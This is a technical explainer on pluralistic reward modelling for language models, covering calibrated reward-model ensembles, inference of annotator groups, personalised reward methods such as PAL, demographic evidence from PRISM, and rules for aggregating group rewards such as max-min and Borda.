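The constant is the same for every ensemble, so it still makes sense to choose the ensemble with the lowest measured error. But the measured error is hard to interpret on its own. If people were evenly divided on every pair and four of them voted on each, even a perfect ensemble would have an expected measured error of 0.0625, which corresponds to a typical error of 25 percentage points.

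Halpern and colleagues also bound how far the measured error can be from its expected value on new data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap for every ensemble of $k$ members is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2d'\log(eN/d')}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2N}}, \qquad d' = 20(d+1)k\log\big(2(d+1)k\big)$$

Here $d$ is the VC dimension of the reward models, the largest number of comparisons for which they can produce every possible combination of answers. If the underlying language model is frozen and only a linear output layer is trained, $d$ is at most the number of values in the model's representation of a response. The term inside the square root grows slightly faster than $k$, which favours small ensembles.

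The bound is too loose to be informative for the models in the experiments. Llama-3-8B represents a response with 4,096 values, so an ensemble of eight has a $d'$ of about 7.3 million. The bound then falls below 1, the largest possible error, only when the dataset has about 39 million pairs, while the largest dataset used has 263,256. Bounds like this usually greatly overestimate the error of neural networks, so this is no reason to expect failure on new prompts, but evidence of success has to come from experiments.

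### Training one model at a time

Ideally, engineers would choose all the reward models and weights together to minimise the measured error. Halpern and colleagues thought this would take too much computation, so they used forward stagewise additive modelling, an established statistical method that adds one model at a time. The procedure has four steps.

1. Turn a language model that has already learned to follow instructions into a reward model, and train it to match the soft labels. The loss is the squared difference between the share of votes for $y$ and $\sigma(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))$.
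2. For each pair, compute the remaining error $e_j = \tilde p - \hat p_{j-1}$, where $\tilde p$ is the share of votes and $\hat p_{j-1}$ is the share given by the members trained so far.
3. Train another copy of the starting model on that error by minimising
$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(e_j(x,y,y') - \sigma(r_j(x,y) - r_j(x,y'))\big)^2\Big]$$
4. Add the new model, choose all the weights again to minimise the squared error on the training data, and return to step 2. Stop after a fixed number of rounds or when the error on held-out data stops improving.

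The sigmoid in step 3 replaces a vote of 0 or 1 because gradient-based training needs a smooth function. Training computation grows in proportion to the number of members, because each member needs its own training run. Halpern and colleagues trained each member for one pass through the data, using a single Nvidia H100 processor.

If the ensemble is already right about a pair, the remaining error is 0, so the loss in step 3 pushes the sigmoid towards 0, as if the new model should prefer whichever response came second. Showing each pair in both orders fixes this, because averaging the two versions of the loss makes the sigmoid's effective target $0.5 + e_j$. The new model then learns to prefer $y$ when the ensemble gives $y$ too little support, and learns no preference when the ensemble is right.

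The 60/40 population shows how the rounds work. The table assumes that every pair appears equally often and in both orders during training, and that each model reaches the lowest possible loss.

| Round | Order the new model learns | Weights after the round | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b, a, c | 1 | 0.173 |
| 2 | c, a, b | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.062 |
| 3 | a, b, c | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.027 |
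| 4 | b, c, a | 0, 0, 0.6, 0.4 | 0 |

The first model learns the Borda order, which gives *a* no support against *b* and too much support against *c*. The second model corrects both errors by ranking *c* above *a* and *a* above *b*. By the fourth round, the procedure has found both of the population's real rankings, and re-optimising the weights removes the first two models.

Stopping early would be risky, though. After two rounds the calibration error has fallen by almost two thirds, but a third of the weight belongs to a model that ranks c first, which nobody in this population does. Everyone prefers b to c. A system that sampled members by weight and used strongly optimised policies would produce c about a third of the time. The procedure trains each model to correct the others, so an intermediate member can improve the shares without representing anyone's view.

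### Tests on four datasets

Most public datasets have only one vote per pair, or record only the majority. Halpern and colleagues found four with several votes per pair.

| Dataset | Material | Pairs | Voters | Average votes per pair | Average size of majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Answers to instructions | 9,413 | Crowdworkers and experts | 4 | 63% |
| PersonalLLM | Answers to mixed prompts | 263,256 | Reward models | 10 | 76% |
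| HelpSteer2 | Answers to mostly real user queries | 21,000 | Skilled annotators | 3.5 | 74% |
| Reddit TL;DR | Summaries of posts | 3,217 | Human labellers | 7.56 | 84% |

The experiments used eight reward models per dataset, each trained from Llama-3-8B, a small Meta model from 2024. In the main description of the method, everything except the new output layer is frozen at first, but in the appendix, training updates all of the model's parameters. Updating them all would weaken the generalisation bound further, because it allows many more possible reward functions.

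The baseline for the ensembles was the lowest error that any single deterministic reward function could achieve. Such a function prefers one response outright, so its predicted share is always 0 or 1. Its error is lowest when it sides with the majority on every pair, which gives an average squared error of $\min(\tilde p^2, (1-\tilde p)^2)$. On held-out prompts, ensembles of two to four members had a lower error than this baseline on all four datasets. Improvements levelled off at around six members.

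The floor is easy to beat without any information about preferences, even though it assumes a model that predicts every majority correctly, which no real model can do. The floor exceeds the error from always predicting a 50/50 split by exactly $0.75 - \bar m$, where $\bar m$ is the average size of the majority. This difference is 0.12 on MultiPref and 0.01 on HelpSteer2. Any reward function paired with its exact reverse, at equal weights, always predicts a 50/50 split, so an ensemble of two can pass the test on these datasets even if its members score responses at random.

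On the other two datasets the floor is lower than the error of the constant prediction, by 0.01 on PersonalLLM and 0.09 on Reddit TL;DR, so beating the floor there required information about which response people prefer, but not about which pairs they disagree on. An ensemble of two models, one that always picks the response the majority prefers, with weight $\bar m$, and its exact reverse, with weight $1 - \bar m$, would predict the same split on every pair and still beat the floor by $(1-\bar m)^2$, or about 0.026 on Reddit TL;DR.

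A more informative comparison would use a single reward model that outputs probabilities. The procedure already trains one in its first round, when it fits $\sigma(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))$ to the shares of votes. Using that model's output as the predicted share would take an eighth as much training as the full ensemble. In the 60/40 example, a Bradley-Terry reward used this way has less than a third of the error of the best single ranking. Halpern and colleagues have a reason to leave such models out, because they want a set of viewpoints that can each train a policy, and a predicted 60% does not supply the two viewpoints. But without this baseline, nobody can tell whether the ensemble predicts disagreement any better than an ordinary reward model trained on soft labels.

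### How much disagreement the data contain

The human votes may not contain much stable disagreement to learn. If four annotators flipped coins, the majority would contain 69% of them on average, because small samples are often lopsided by chance. MultiPref's average is 63%, lower than coin flips would produce. HelpSteer2 has three to five annotators per pair, so coin flips would give about 72–73%, and the actual figure is 74%. Some of this may be due to ties, which were discarded from MultiPref. Even so, these averages give little sign that the annotators were expressing consistent preferences, whether shared or opposed. Reddit TL;DR, at 84%, clearly contains real agreement, but it is the smallest of the four datasets and covers only summaries.

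The votes in PersonalLLM come from ten reward models with different training, not from humans, and each model votes for the response it scores higher. PersonalLLM is therefore poor evidence about people, but it is a clean test of the method because its population matches the assumptions of the theorems. Every voter has a reward function, a perfectly calibrated ensemble of ten exists, and the vote shares have no sampling noise because all ten models vote. Success on PersonalLLM shows that the procedure can partly recover a known mixture of reward functions from its vote shares.

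The tests also don't match the definition of calibration, which averages over responses from the starting model, Llama-3-8B. The responses in these datasets come from many systems, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and several Llama models, so an ensemble that scores well on them may be less well calibrated on Llama-3-8B's own responses.

### Are the members really different?

If all eight reward models in an ensemble ranked responses the same way, one would be enough. To test for this, Halpern and colleagues took 50 prompts, generated 100 varied responses to each, and had every model rank the responses. For three of the datasets, the prompts came from PRISM, a collection that covers values and controversial topics. They computed Kendall's $\tau$ for each pair of models, a correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The models' rankings differed noticeably,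 with the highest correlations on Reddit TL;DR.

Low correlation between reward models is hard to interpret because $\tau$ would be near 0 both for models that represent unrelated human values and for models that score responses at random. A more convincing test would check whether each model predicts the choices of some real people, which requires knowing which votes came from the same person.

The sample outputs suggest fairly mild differences between ensemble members. When the question was whether the Bible is based on facts, the first five members' top choices were all cautious and neutral, and they varied mainly in length and emphasis. For the most difficult sport, the first and fifth members appear to have chosen the same response. On how long capitalism has until it fails, the first member chose a response that disputed the premise, while others chose responses listing ways capitalism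 might decline. The researchers picked these prompts to illustrate their point, so typical differences may be smaller.

They also did not train any policies. Instead, they used each member's highest-ranked response out of 100, a technique called best-of-N sampling, as a substitute for what a trained policy would produce. This is a reasonable way to see which ordinary responses a member scores highly. It cannot show what happens under reinforcement learning, which can push a policy towards responses that the starting model would almost never write, and reward hacking tends to appear in those responses.

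### A single-model successor

In the closest follow-up from 2026, *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues keep the soft labels but train one model instead of an ensemble. The model gives each response a mean reward $r$ and a spread $s$, as in distributional preference learning. They point out that pairwise comparisons alone cannot determine these values, because multiplying every mean and spread by the same constant leaves all the predicted shares unchanged.

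Their solution adds two coarse labels for individual responses, which record whether a response is above a low quality threshold $\tau_1$ and whether it is above a higher one, $\tau_2$. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the probabilities of passing each threshold, and $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the corresponding points on the standard normal curve, then

$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1$$

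so the two probabilities determine both the mean and the spread. Preference datasets rarely include such labels, so Fang and colleagues obtained them from other reward models or from language models acting as judges. This means that the scale of disagreement partly reflects a machine's opinion of quality. They report better results than the methods they compared against on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, PersonalLLM and a newer dataset, HelpSteer3, both in predicting preferences and in improving a language model's responses.

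A model of this kind can fit some populations that a single Bradley-Terry reward cannot. With means of 25.8, 1 and 0 for a, b and c, and spreads of 100, 0.1 and 0.1, the model predicts that 59.8% of the 60/40 population prefer a to b, 60.2% prefer a to c and almost 100% prefer b to c. It cannot fit a majority cycle, because it always predicts that most people prefer the response with the higher mean, and the means have a fixed order. Three weighted rankings reproduce the two-thirds cycle exactly.

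The larger difference is that the model has no separate reward function for the 40% who rank *a* last. It correctly marks *a* as divisive by giving it a very large spread, but a policy trained on its mean rewards would almost always produce *a*.

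## What changes when annotators can be sorted into groups?

The training procedure described so far uses only the share of votes for each response. Many datasets also record who cast each vote, using either an anonymous identifier that links one person's answers or a profile with details such as age and country. With this information, engineers can train a reward model on the answers of people who agree with each other, instead of hoping that distinct viewpoints emerge from pooled votes.

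### Known groups

If engineers know each annotator's group and each group's share of the population, they can train one reward model per group and weight each model by its group's share. In the 60/40 population, if they can tell which annotators hold which ranking, two ordinary training runs give a perfectly calibrated ensemble, which the stagewise procedure needed four rounds to find. Weighting by population share also corrects for over-represented groups in the annotator sample.

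This works well only if people within each group agree. Let $\alpha_g$ be the population share of group $g$, and $p_g$ the fraction of the group that prefers response $y$ to $y'$. If each group's reward model sides with its majority, the gap between the ensemble's share and the population's share on that pair is

$$\sum_g \alpha_g\big(\mathbf{1}[p_g > \tfrac12] - p_g\big)$$

Suppose an ensemble has one reward model for each of two equally large groups, and each model sides with its group's majority. If 80% of the first group and 40% of the second prefer $y$, half the models prefer $y$, compared with 60% of people, so the ensemble is off by 10 percentage points. A single reward function that sided with the overall majority would be off by 40 points. But if the figures are 80% and 60%, both models prefer $y$, and the ensemble is off by 30 points, as a single reward function would be. Sorting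 people into groups therefore helps only on pairs where the groups' majorities differ. Engineers could train a small calibrated ensemble for each group to capture disagreement within it, but this would require more data and more training runs.

### Unknown groups

When nobody knows the groups but each person has answered several questions, engineers can infer the groups and the rewards together. They start with $K$ rough reward functions and alternate two steps. The first assigns each person $i$ to the reward function that best explains that person's choices:

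$$g(i) = \arg\max_{k}\sum_{j}\log \sigma\big(r_k(x_{ij},y^+_{ij}) - r_k(x_{ij},y^-_{ij})\big)$$

where $j$ runs over the person's comparisons. The second step refits each $r_k$ to the people assigned to it.

Suppose five people each choose between a concise and a detailed answer ten times. The first starting reward function predicts that a person will choose the concise answer 90% of the time, and the second predicts 60%. The likelihoods below are the probabilities of each person's exact sequence of choices under each function, multiplied by 1,000.

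| Person | Concise choices out of 10 | Likelihood under reward 1 | Likelihood under reward 2 | Assigned to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 38.7 | 4.0 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 4.3 | 2.7 | 1 |
| C | 7 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| D | 2 | below 0.001 | 0.24 | 2 |
| E | 1 | below 0.001 | 0.16 | 2 |

The round ends with refitting each reward to its group's choices. A and B chose the concise answer 17 times out of 20, so reward 1 now gives it an 85% chance of being chosen. The other three people chose it 10 times out of 30, so reward 2 gives it a 33% chance. In the next round, C moves to the first group because C's choices are about eight times as likely under reward 1 as under reward 2. The predictions settle at 80% and 15%, with three people in the first group and two in the second.

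A single reward model trained on the same answers would predict a 54% chance of choosing the concise answer for everyone, which fits none of the five annotators. The total would have been the same if each of them had chosen concise answers five or six times, but then there would have been no groups to find. We can distinguish the two cases by looking at how each person's answers relate to one another.

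Each round can only improve the fit, but the procedure can settle on a poor solution, so engineers usually try several starting points. A common variant, expectation-maximisation, gives each person a probability of belonging to each group instead of a firm assignment. Both versions weight each member of the ensemble by the fraction of people in its group, so the result is a proportional ensemble of the annotators. MaxMin-RLHF also learns group rewards, but uses them to train one policy for the worst-served group. More groups always fit the training answers at least as well, so engineers have to choose $K$ using held-out answers. Even unlimited answers may not determine the groups.

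Sorting real annotators into groups has improved reward models' predictions only slightly. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) applied a clustering method that Park and colleagues proposed in 2024. They learned a list of 16 numbers to represent each of 21 workers from the Reddit TL;DR summarisation dataset, then split the workers into two groups by similarity. A reward model trained on all 21 workers predicted 52.1% of held-out choices, while the two group models predicted 53.2% and 52.7%. A coin flip would get 50%, so none of these models had learned much about anyone's preferences. The pooled figure is an average over both groups, so part of the one-point difference could come from how hard each group's comparisons were.

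### A test with simulated groups

Gains are larger when researchers build the groups themselves. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) simulated 60 raters who made 971 comparisons over 20 prompts. Twenty raters preferred concise responses, twenty detailed ones and twenty technical, formal ones, with 80–85% consistency. The researchers sorted the raters into three clusters by the text and length of the responses they preferred, then trained a simple reward model for each cluster.

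| | One reward model | One per cluster |
|---|---|---|
| All raters | 46.9% | 67.9% |
| Mode 0 | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Mode 1 | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Mode 2 | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| Gap between best and worst | 15.9 points | 9.6 points |

The paper attributes the pooled model's failure to averaging, in which majority preferences crowd out minority ones. But the three simulated groups are the same size, so none is a majority, although the paper labels one that way. The pooled model also did worse than averaging can explain. When three equal groups each prefer one of two responses, at least two groups must agree, so a reward function that sided with those two should match roughly 61% of choices at this level of consistency. The pooled model's score of 46.9% suggests it had learned almost nothing, which inflates the 21-point improvement.

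The narrower gap between groups is even weaker evidence. The researchers held out 15 raters, a quarter of the total, for testing. If the accuracies come from those raters, each group's accuracy is based on about 80 comparisons and has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the gap could easily have fallen from 15.9 to 9.6 by chance.

Simulated groups are also much more distinct than real ones. Each simulated rater followed one of three fixed profiles, defined largely by length, while real people have many partly overlapping tastes. Even so, the clusters only partly matched the true groups, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.443 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is the match expected by chance).

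### Placing each person in a shared space

Firm groups force people with mixed tastes into one box. *PAL*, a method from 2025 whose name refers to pluralistic alignment, lets each person be a blend. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, learn $K$ prototypes from everyone's data and give each person $i$ non-negative weights $w_{ik}$ that sum to one. In one version, the person's reward is

$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\,\langle f(y),\, g_k(x)\rangle$$

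Here $f$ turns a response into a list of numbers, $g_k$ turns the prompt into the list that prototype $k$ favours, and the angle brackets measure how well the two lists match. After training, $f$ and the prototypes are fixed, so PAL only has to estimate $K$ weights for a new person, which it can do from a few answers. Under simplifying assumptions and with enough people in the training data, the number of answers needed per person grows with $K$ instead of with the length of the list $f$ produces, which is much larger.

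PAL was tested on a version of Reddit TL;DR in which most users always prefer longer summaries and a minority always prefer shorter ones. It was compared with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference comparisons without a separate reward model, and with a personalised version of DPO that learns a short code for each user.

| Method | Accuracy for known users | Accuracy for new users |
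|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| Personalised DPO | 91.0% | 55.3% |
| PAL, with a frozen language model | 79.5% | 74.7% |
| PAL, training the whole model | 92.8% | 91.6% |

The larger PAL model used about 6.3 billion fewer parameters than personalised DPO. PAL led by 36 points on new users, but the comparison favoured it because it saw ten answers from each of them, while personalised DPO treated them all as one generic user. Ten answers are also plenty when the model only has to learn whether someone likes long or short summaries.

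On Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of real people's choices between generated images, PAL trained only 6.3 million parameters on top of a frozen image model. It scored 70.5% on test pairs that no competing model had trained on, compared with 68.0% for PickScore, a reward model with 986 million parameters. This is good evidence that PAL is efficient, but not that the annotators' tastes differed, because PAL beat earlier models even with a single prototype. Chen and colleagues suspect that strict instructions to annotators make such datasets uniform. When they added colour filters to the images and simulated one group that liked red and another that liked blue, PAL scored 95.2%, compared with 75.4% for a single reward model.

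PAL can only represent people whose tastes are blends of its prototypes. If the prototypes stand for concise and detailed writing, no weighting of them describes a person who mainly wants humour.

An earlier method, variational preference learning, has no prototypes at all. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, trained a network called an encoder to read a few of a person's answers and output a probability distribution $q$ over a hidden list of numbers $z$. The reward model takes $z$ as an extra input. Training maximises

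$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\big[\log P(\text{the person's other choices} \mid z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The first term rewards a $z$ that predicts the person's other choices, and the second keeps $q$ close to a fixed starting distribution $p$.

The researchers built two artificial users from a public dataset, one who judged by helpfulness and one by honesty, and removed the pairs on which both agreed. A small GPT-2 reward model using their method reached 74.8% accuracy, while an ordinary reward model and distributional preference learning both stayed near 50%. With four artificial users, the method's accuracy fell to 61.5%, against 53.5% for the ordinary model. The work's main contribution was to show that a few answers can be enough to tailor a reward model. It also showed a practical difficulty, which is that comparisons don't put different people's rewards on a common scale. In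 simulated robot tasks, the researchers got better policies by replacing each reward with the probability that the person would prefer that option to a random alternative, which is a Borda score for one person.

A newer approach leaves the adaptation to a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. In Sun, Xu and Wei's *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), the network receives example comparisons from a new person and predicts that person's next choice without any retraining. For a simplified one-layer network, they proved that a bias can remain even with unlimited examples. The network summarises the examples as an average, which tends towards

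$$\mu(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\tanh(\tfrac12\phi^\top\theta)\,\phi\big]$$

where $\phi$ is the difference between two responses' features and $\theta$ describes the person's reward. It then multiplies this average by a fixed matrix. The $\tanh$ curve flattens as preferences get stronger, so no fixed matrix can recover every possible $\theta$.

The researchers conclude that binary choices alone make adaptation to unseen people impossible, but their theorem doesn't prove this. If choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and the features are known and varied enough, ordinary logistic regression recovers $\theta$ from enough comparisons. The limit comes from their simplified network, although GPT-2's accuracy also fell in their tests, from 92.5% on familiar kinds of people to 69.4% on unfamiliar ones. Adding response times, which tend to be shorter when a preference is strong, raised accuracy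 on unfamiliar kinds of people to 87.5%. In data from 42 real people choosing between gambles over foods, response times raised accuracy on unfamiliar people from 63.1% to 70.5% with 16 examples. The theory assumes averages over many people who share the same reward, which fits poorly with a method meant to adapt to individuals.

### From personal models to a proportional ensemble

PAL, variational preference learning and in-context adaptation all produce personal reward models. None attaches population weights to its components, though PAL's personal weights are easy to mistake for population weights. Suppose the first of two prototypes scores a one point above b, the second scores b one point above a, and everyone has personal weights of 0.6 on the first and 0.4 on the second. Everyone's reward for a is 0.2 higher than for b, so everyone prefers a. An ensemble that used 0.6 and 0.4 as population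 weights would wrongly predict that 40% of people prefer b.

Engineers can get a proportional ensemble by giving equal weight to the inferred reward functions of $k$ randomly drawn annotators. The sampling bound of $1/(4k)$ then applies, plus any error from inferring the rewards. In PAL, each extra member adds only $K$ numbers, far fewer than a separate neural network for each person would need. Published tests of these methods mostly measure how well they predict individuals, so we don't know how well calibrated such an ensemble would be.

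### Do demographic groups predict preferences?

Developers rarely know which annotators share a reward function, so the "known groups" are usually demographic. Critics object that these groups explain little of the variation between people, and that groups narrow enough to explain more would have too few members to train on.

One of the best sources of evidence is *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024), which links the profiles of 1,500 people from 75 countries to their ratings of responses from 21 language models. Group membership had some effect. After the researchers controlled for the type of conversation, 11% of the associations between identity and topic were significant at a level where chance alone would produce about 1%. Model rankings also varied by region. One model dropped seven places among participants in Asia, and another rose seven among those in Africa.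 Average welfare in the US sample was lower when only men chose a model for everyone than when a representative panel of the same size chose.

These results are weaker evidence about preferences than they first appear, because choosing a topic is not the same as preferring a response. Samples of 100 people were also noisy enough to spread support fairly evenly over the top ten models, so some of the regional shifts may be due to chance. People also disagreed when they asked the same question. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) cautions about PRISM's design, citing evidence that recruiting people from many backgrounds does not guarantee diverse preferences.

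A more direct test is whether an annotator's demographic profile helps predict their individual judgments. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei et al., 2025) combined five datasets of ratings by 2,614 annotators, who had judged texts for qualities such as offensiveness, politeness and safety. Llama 3 8B was trained to predict each rating from the text alone, from the text and the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or from the text and an arbitrary identifier for the annotator. The profile improved predictions a little, but much less than the identifier did, and adding the profile to the identifier did not help further. Profiles were almost useless for predicting the ratings of annotators absent from the training data.

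The gains from profiles came mainly from annotators whose combination of four attributes was unique in the data, so the model could use the profile to identify the individual. Common profiles gave no consistent gain. This result supports both halves of the critics' objection, since the profiles that helped most were those with only one person to learn from.

This evidence is limited, however, to annotators in the US who rated texts instead of choosing between responses. Orlikowski and colleagues cite an earlier study by Fleisig and colleagues in which demographic details worked better than identifiers. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, suggests that group identity often matters for socially charged judgments but not consistently for tasks such as judging sentiment or word similarity. The survey also cites evidence that moral values influence judgments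 of offensiveness more than geography or culture does.

PRISM illustrates the shortage of data. Its US sample has about 300 people, so splitting it by two genders, three age bands and four ethnic groups would leave an average of 12.5 people per group. In a group that small, the estimated share of people with a given preference can have a standard error of 14 percentage points. Some contested views are also rare. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, read all 1,500 participants' written instructions for an ideal AI and found that 131 people wanted it to seem human, 76 wanted it not to, and most never mentioned the subject. A group of 12 or 13 people would include, on average, fewer than one of the 76.

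### Groups defined by answers

Methods that infer groups from answers avoid this problem because they don't assume that people of the same age or ethnicity agree. Someone who dislikes human-like chatbots can be grouped with people in other countries who feel the same way, and the developer needs no sensitive personal data. The success of annotator identifiers in *Beyond Demographics* supports this approach. Models given these identifiers also predicted the spread of ratings more accurately on the texts annotators disagreed on most, and a proportional ensemble needs this kind of accuracy.

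But stable differences between individuals may not form a few clear groups, and they may be too small to matter much. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 of the original PRISM participants returned two years later to compare four models blind. The first was a generic Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The second was the same model fine-tuned on everyone's pooled ratings, and the third also learned from each participant's own earlier ratings through personalised DPO. The fourth was a generic model whose prompt contained the participant's demographic details and sometimes a summary of their preferences.

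Participants chose the personalised model's first response 31.8% of the time, the pooled model's 28.5%, the generic model's 22.0% and the prompted model's 17.7%. After longer conversations, the personalised and pooled models did not differ significantly in how often participants ranked them first, although the personalised model's average rating was 1.5 points higher on a 100-point scale. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on a diverse population rather than from tailoring to individuals. The prompted model's poor result is weaker evidence about demographics, because its responses were shorter and participants favoured longer ones.

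This is the strongest evidence against large gains from sorting people, since it used real participants and their own past answers. Still, it tested only one small model, trained on ratings of short responses from 2023. The pooled model could also pick up some differences between people from the questions they asked. People were also inconsistent, which limits how much any method could gain. The model they rated highest was the one they ranked first only 69% of the time.

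Inferred groups also can't fully replace demographic information, because their weights depend on who happened to annotate. Suppose 70% of younger annotators and 40% of older ones fall into one inferred group, and 80% of annotators are younger. The group's weight would be $0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.64$. If only half of the population is younger, the correct weight is $0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.55$, provided that the annotators in each age group are typical of it. Demographics can therefore improve the weights even when they predict individuals poorly. If the inferred groups were equally common at every age, having too many younger annotators would not distort the weights, so no correction would be needed.

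## How are several reward models combined into one system's behaviour?

Each member of an ensemble gives a response its own score, but a chatbot has to give its user one reply. Designers can merge the scores into one objective and train a single policy on it, or they can keep the members separate and decide how to use them when a request arrives. Different reasonable rules for using the scores can produce different replies from the same ensemble.

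### One population under six rules

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, X, Y and Z. Group A, 55% of the population, values them at 1, 0.5 and 0, respectively. Group B, the other 45%, values them at 0, 0.5 and 1. An ensemble with one reward model per group, weighted 0.55 and 0.45, is perfectly calibrated.

| Rule | Quantity | X | Y | Z | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | Average reward | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | X |
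| Worst-off group | Lower of the two rewards | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | Y |
| Nash welfare | Product of the two rewards | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | Y |
| Borda | Borda score | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | X |
| Maximal lottery | Majority contests won | 2 | 1 | 0 | X |
| Sampling by weight | Probability | 0.55 | 0 | 0.45 | X or Z |

Y is the only response that gives both groups some reward, so it wins on the worst-off group's reward and on Nash welfare. Nash welfare favours equal outcomes more generally. In their survey, Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. Both have a mean of 2, but Nash welfare, the product of the two halves' rewards, is 4 for the first and 3 for the second.

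The results change if a policy may mix responses. A policy that always produces Y gives each group an expected reward of 0.5, as does one that produces X and Z half the time each, so the worst-off rule ranks the two equally. A version of Nash welfare that weights groups by size, $r_A^{0.55}\,r_B^{0.45}$, is highest when the expected reward is 0.55 for group A and 0.45 for group B. Sampling by weight achieves this, but so does producing Y 90% of the time and X 10%.

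### Rewards without a common scale

Doubling group B's rewards, from 0, 0.5 and 1 to 0, 1 and 2, changes nobody's ranking. But the weighted means become 0.55 for X, 0.725 for Y and 0.9 for Z, so the mean now selects the minority's favourite. Adding 1 to each of B's original rewards raises every response's weighted mean by 0.45, so the mean's choice stays the same. But X is then worth 1 to both groups, so it replaces Y as the winner on the worst-off group's reward and on Nash welfare. Neither change affects Borda, the maximal lottery or sampling by weight, because they use only each member's ranking.

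Rewards learned separately for different groups have no common zero point or scale. The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the gaps between rewards, so adding a constant to all of a group's rewards doesn't change the predicted choices. Training determines the size of the gaps, but that size reflects how consistently people choose. If group A's members choose X over Z 73% of the time, the fitted gap is 1. If group B's members choose Z over X 88% of the time, the gap is 2. Group B's members may feel more strongly, or they may just be more alike. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, point out that rescaling a person's rewards leaves that person's best policy unchanged, so nobody can recover the scale by watching what the person does.

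Engineers could rescale each member's scores so that its worst response gets 0 and its best gets 1, but the outcome would then depend on which responses they include. Suppose they add a fourth response that is worth −1 to group A and 0 to group B. After rescaling, group A's member gives X, Y and Z scores of 1, 0.75 and 0.5, while group B's scores stay the same. The weighted mean is now 0.725 for Z and 0.55 for X, so adding a response that is neither group's favourite has changed the winner.

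### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, trained a language model to help whichever group was doing worst. Their objective, in the notation used earlier, is

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_g(x,y)\big] - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})$$

where $r_g$ is the reward function of group $g$. They learned the group rewards with the alternating procedure described earlier. In each round of policy training, they found the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy and updated the policy to raise that group's reward.

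In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the preference data favoured film reviews with positive sentiment and 20% favoured short ones. A policy trained on a single reward wrote positive but long reviews, while the max-min policy wrote short, positive ones. A larger test used Tulu2-7B and three pairs of groups with different preferences, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, preferred each policy's answers to the original model's.

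| Training | Pair 1: larger / smaller group | Pair 2: larger / smaller group | Pair 3: larger / smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
| Single reward, 10:1 split | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

With a 10:1 split, the single-reward policy served the smaller group worse than the original model did. Max-min did 10 to 15 points better for that group and slightly better for the larger one. Each figure comes from only 50 prompts, so its standard error is about 7 points, although the pattern recurs in all three pairs. The baselines all used a single reward model, and none was trained on the weighted mean of the same two group rewards, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the max-min rule and how much from learning a separate reward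 for each group. The result is now mainly of historical interest because the models are old and the groups were artificial.

*MPO* (2025) shows that the max-min objective is a weighted mean with the least favourable weights. For groups A and B, these weights are 50/50, which gives X, Y and Z the same weighted mean of 0.5. The rule ignores population shares, so it would treat group B the same way if it were 1% of the population. Doubling group B's rewards changes the weights to two thirds for A and one third for B. An optimal policy could then produce X two thirds of the time and Z one third. Inflating a group's rewards therefore hurts it under this rule, because the group looks better off than it is, whereas it would help the group under the mean.

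### Comparing ranks instead of rewards

Alamdari and colleagues avoid the scale problem by replacing rewards with ranks. They study systems that take many actions in a changing environment, where each policy determines how often the system takes each action in each situation. The possible lists of these frequencies form a polytope, a shape with flat faces. A person's rank for a policy is the fraction of the polytope's volume taken up by policies the person likes less, which is also the probability that the person prefers the policy to a random one.

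For one prompt and three responses, the polytope is a triangle whose corners are the policies that always produce X, Y or Z. Always producing Y has a rank of 50% for both groups. Always producing X has a rank of 100% for group A and 0% for group B. Rescaling anyone's rewards does not change these ranks.

Voting rules can then use the ranks. Borda adds them up, weighted by group size, and selects X. Quantile fairness maximizes the lowest rank, which gives Y or any mixture with the same expected rewards. The proportional veto core lets any share of the people veto an equal share of the policies. In the example, this leaves only policies with expected rewards of about 0.53 for group A and 0.47 for group B, such as producing Y 95% of the time and X 5%.

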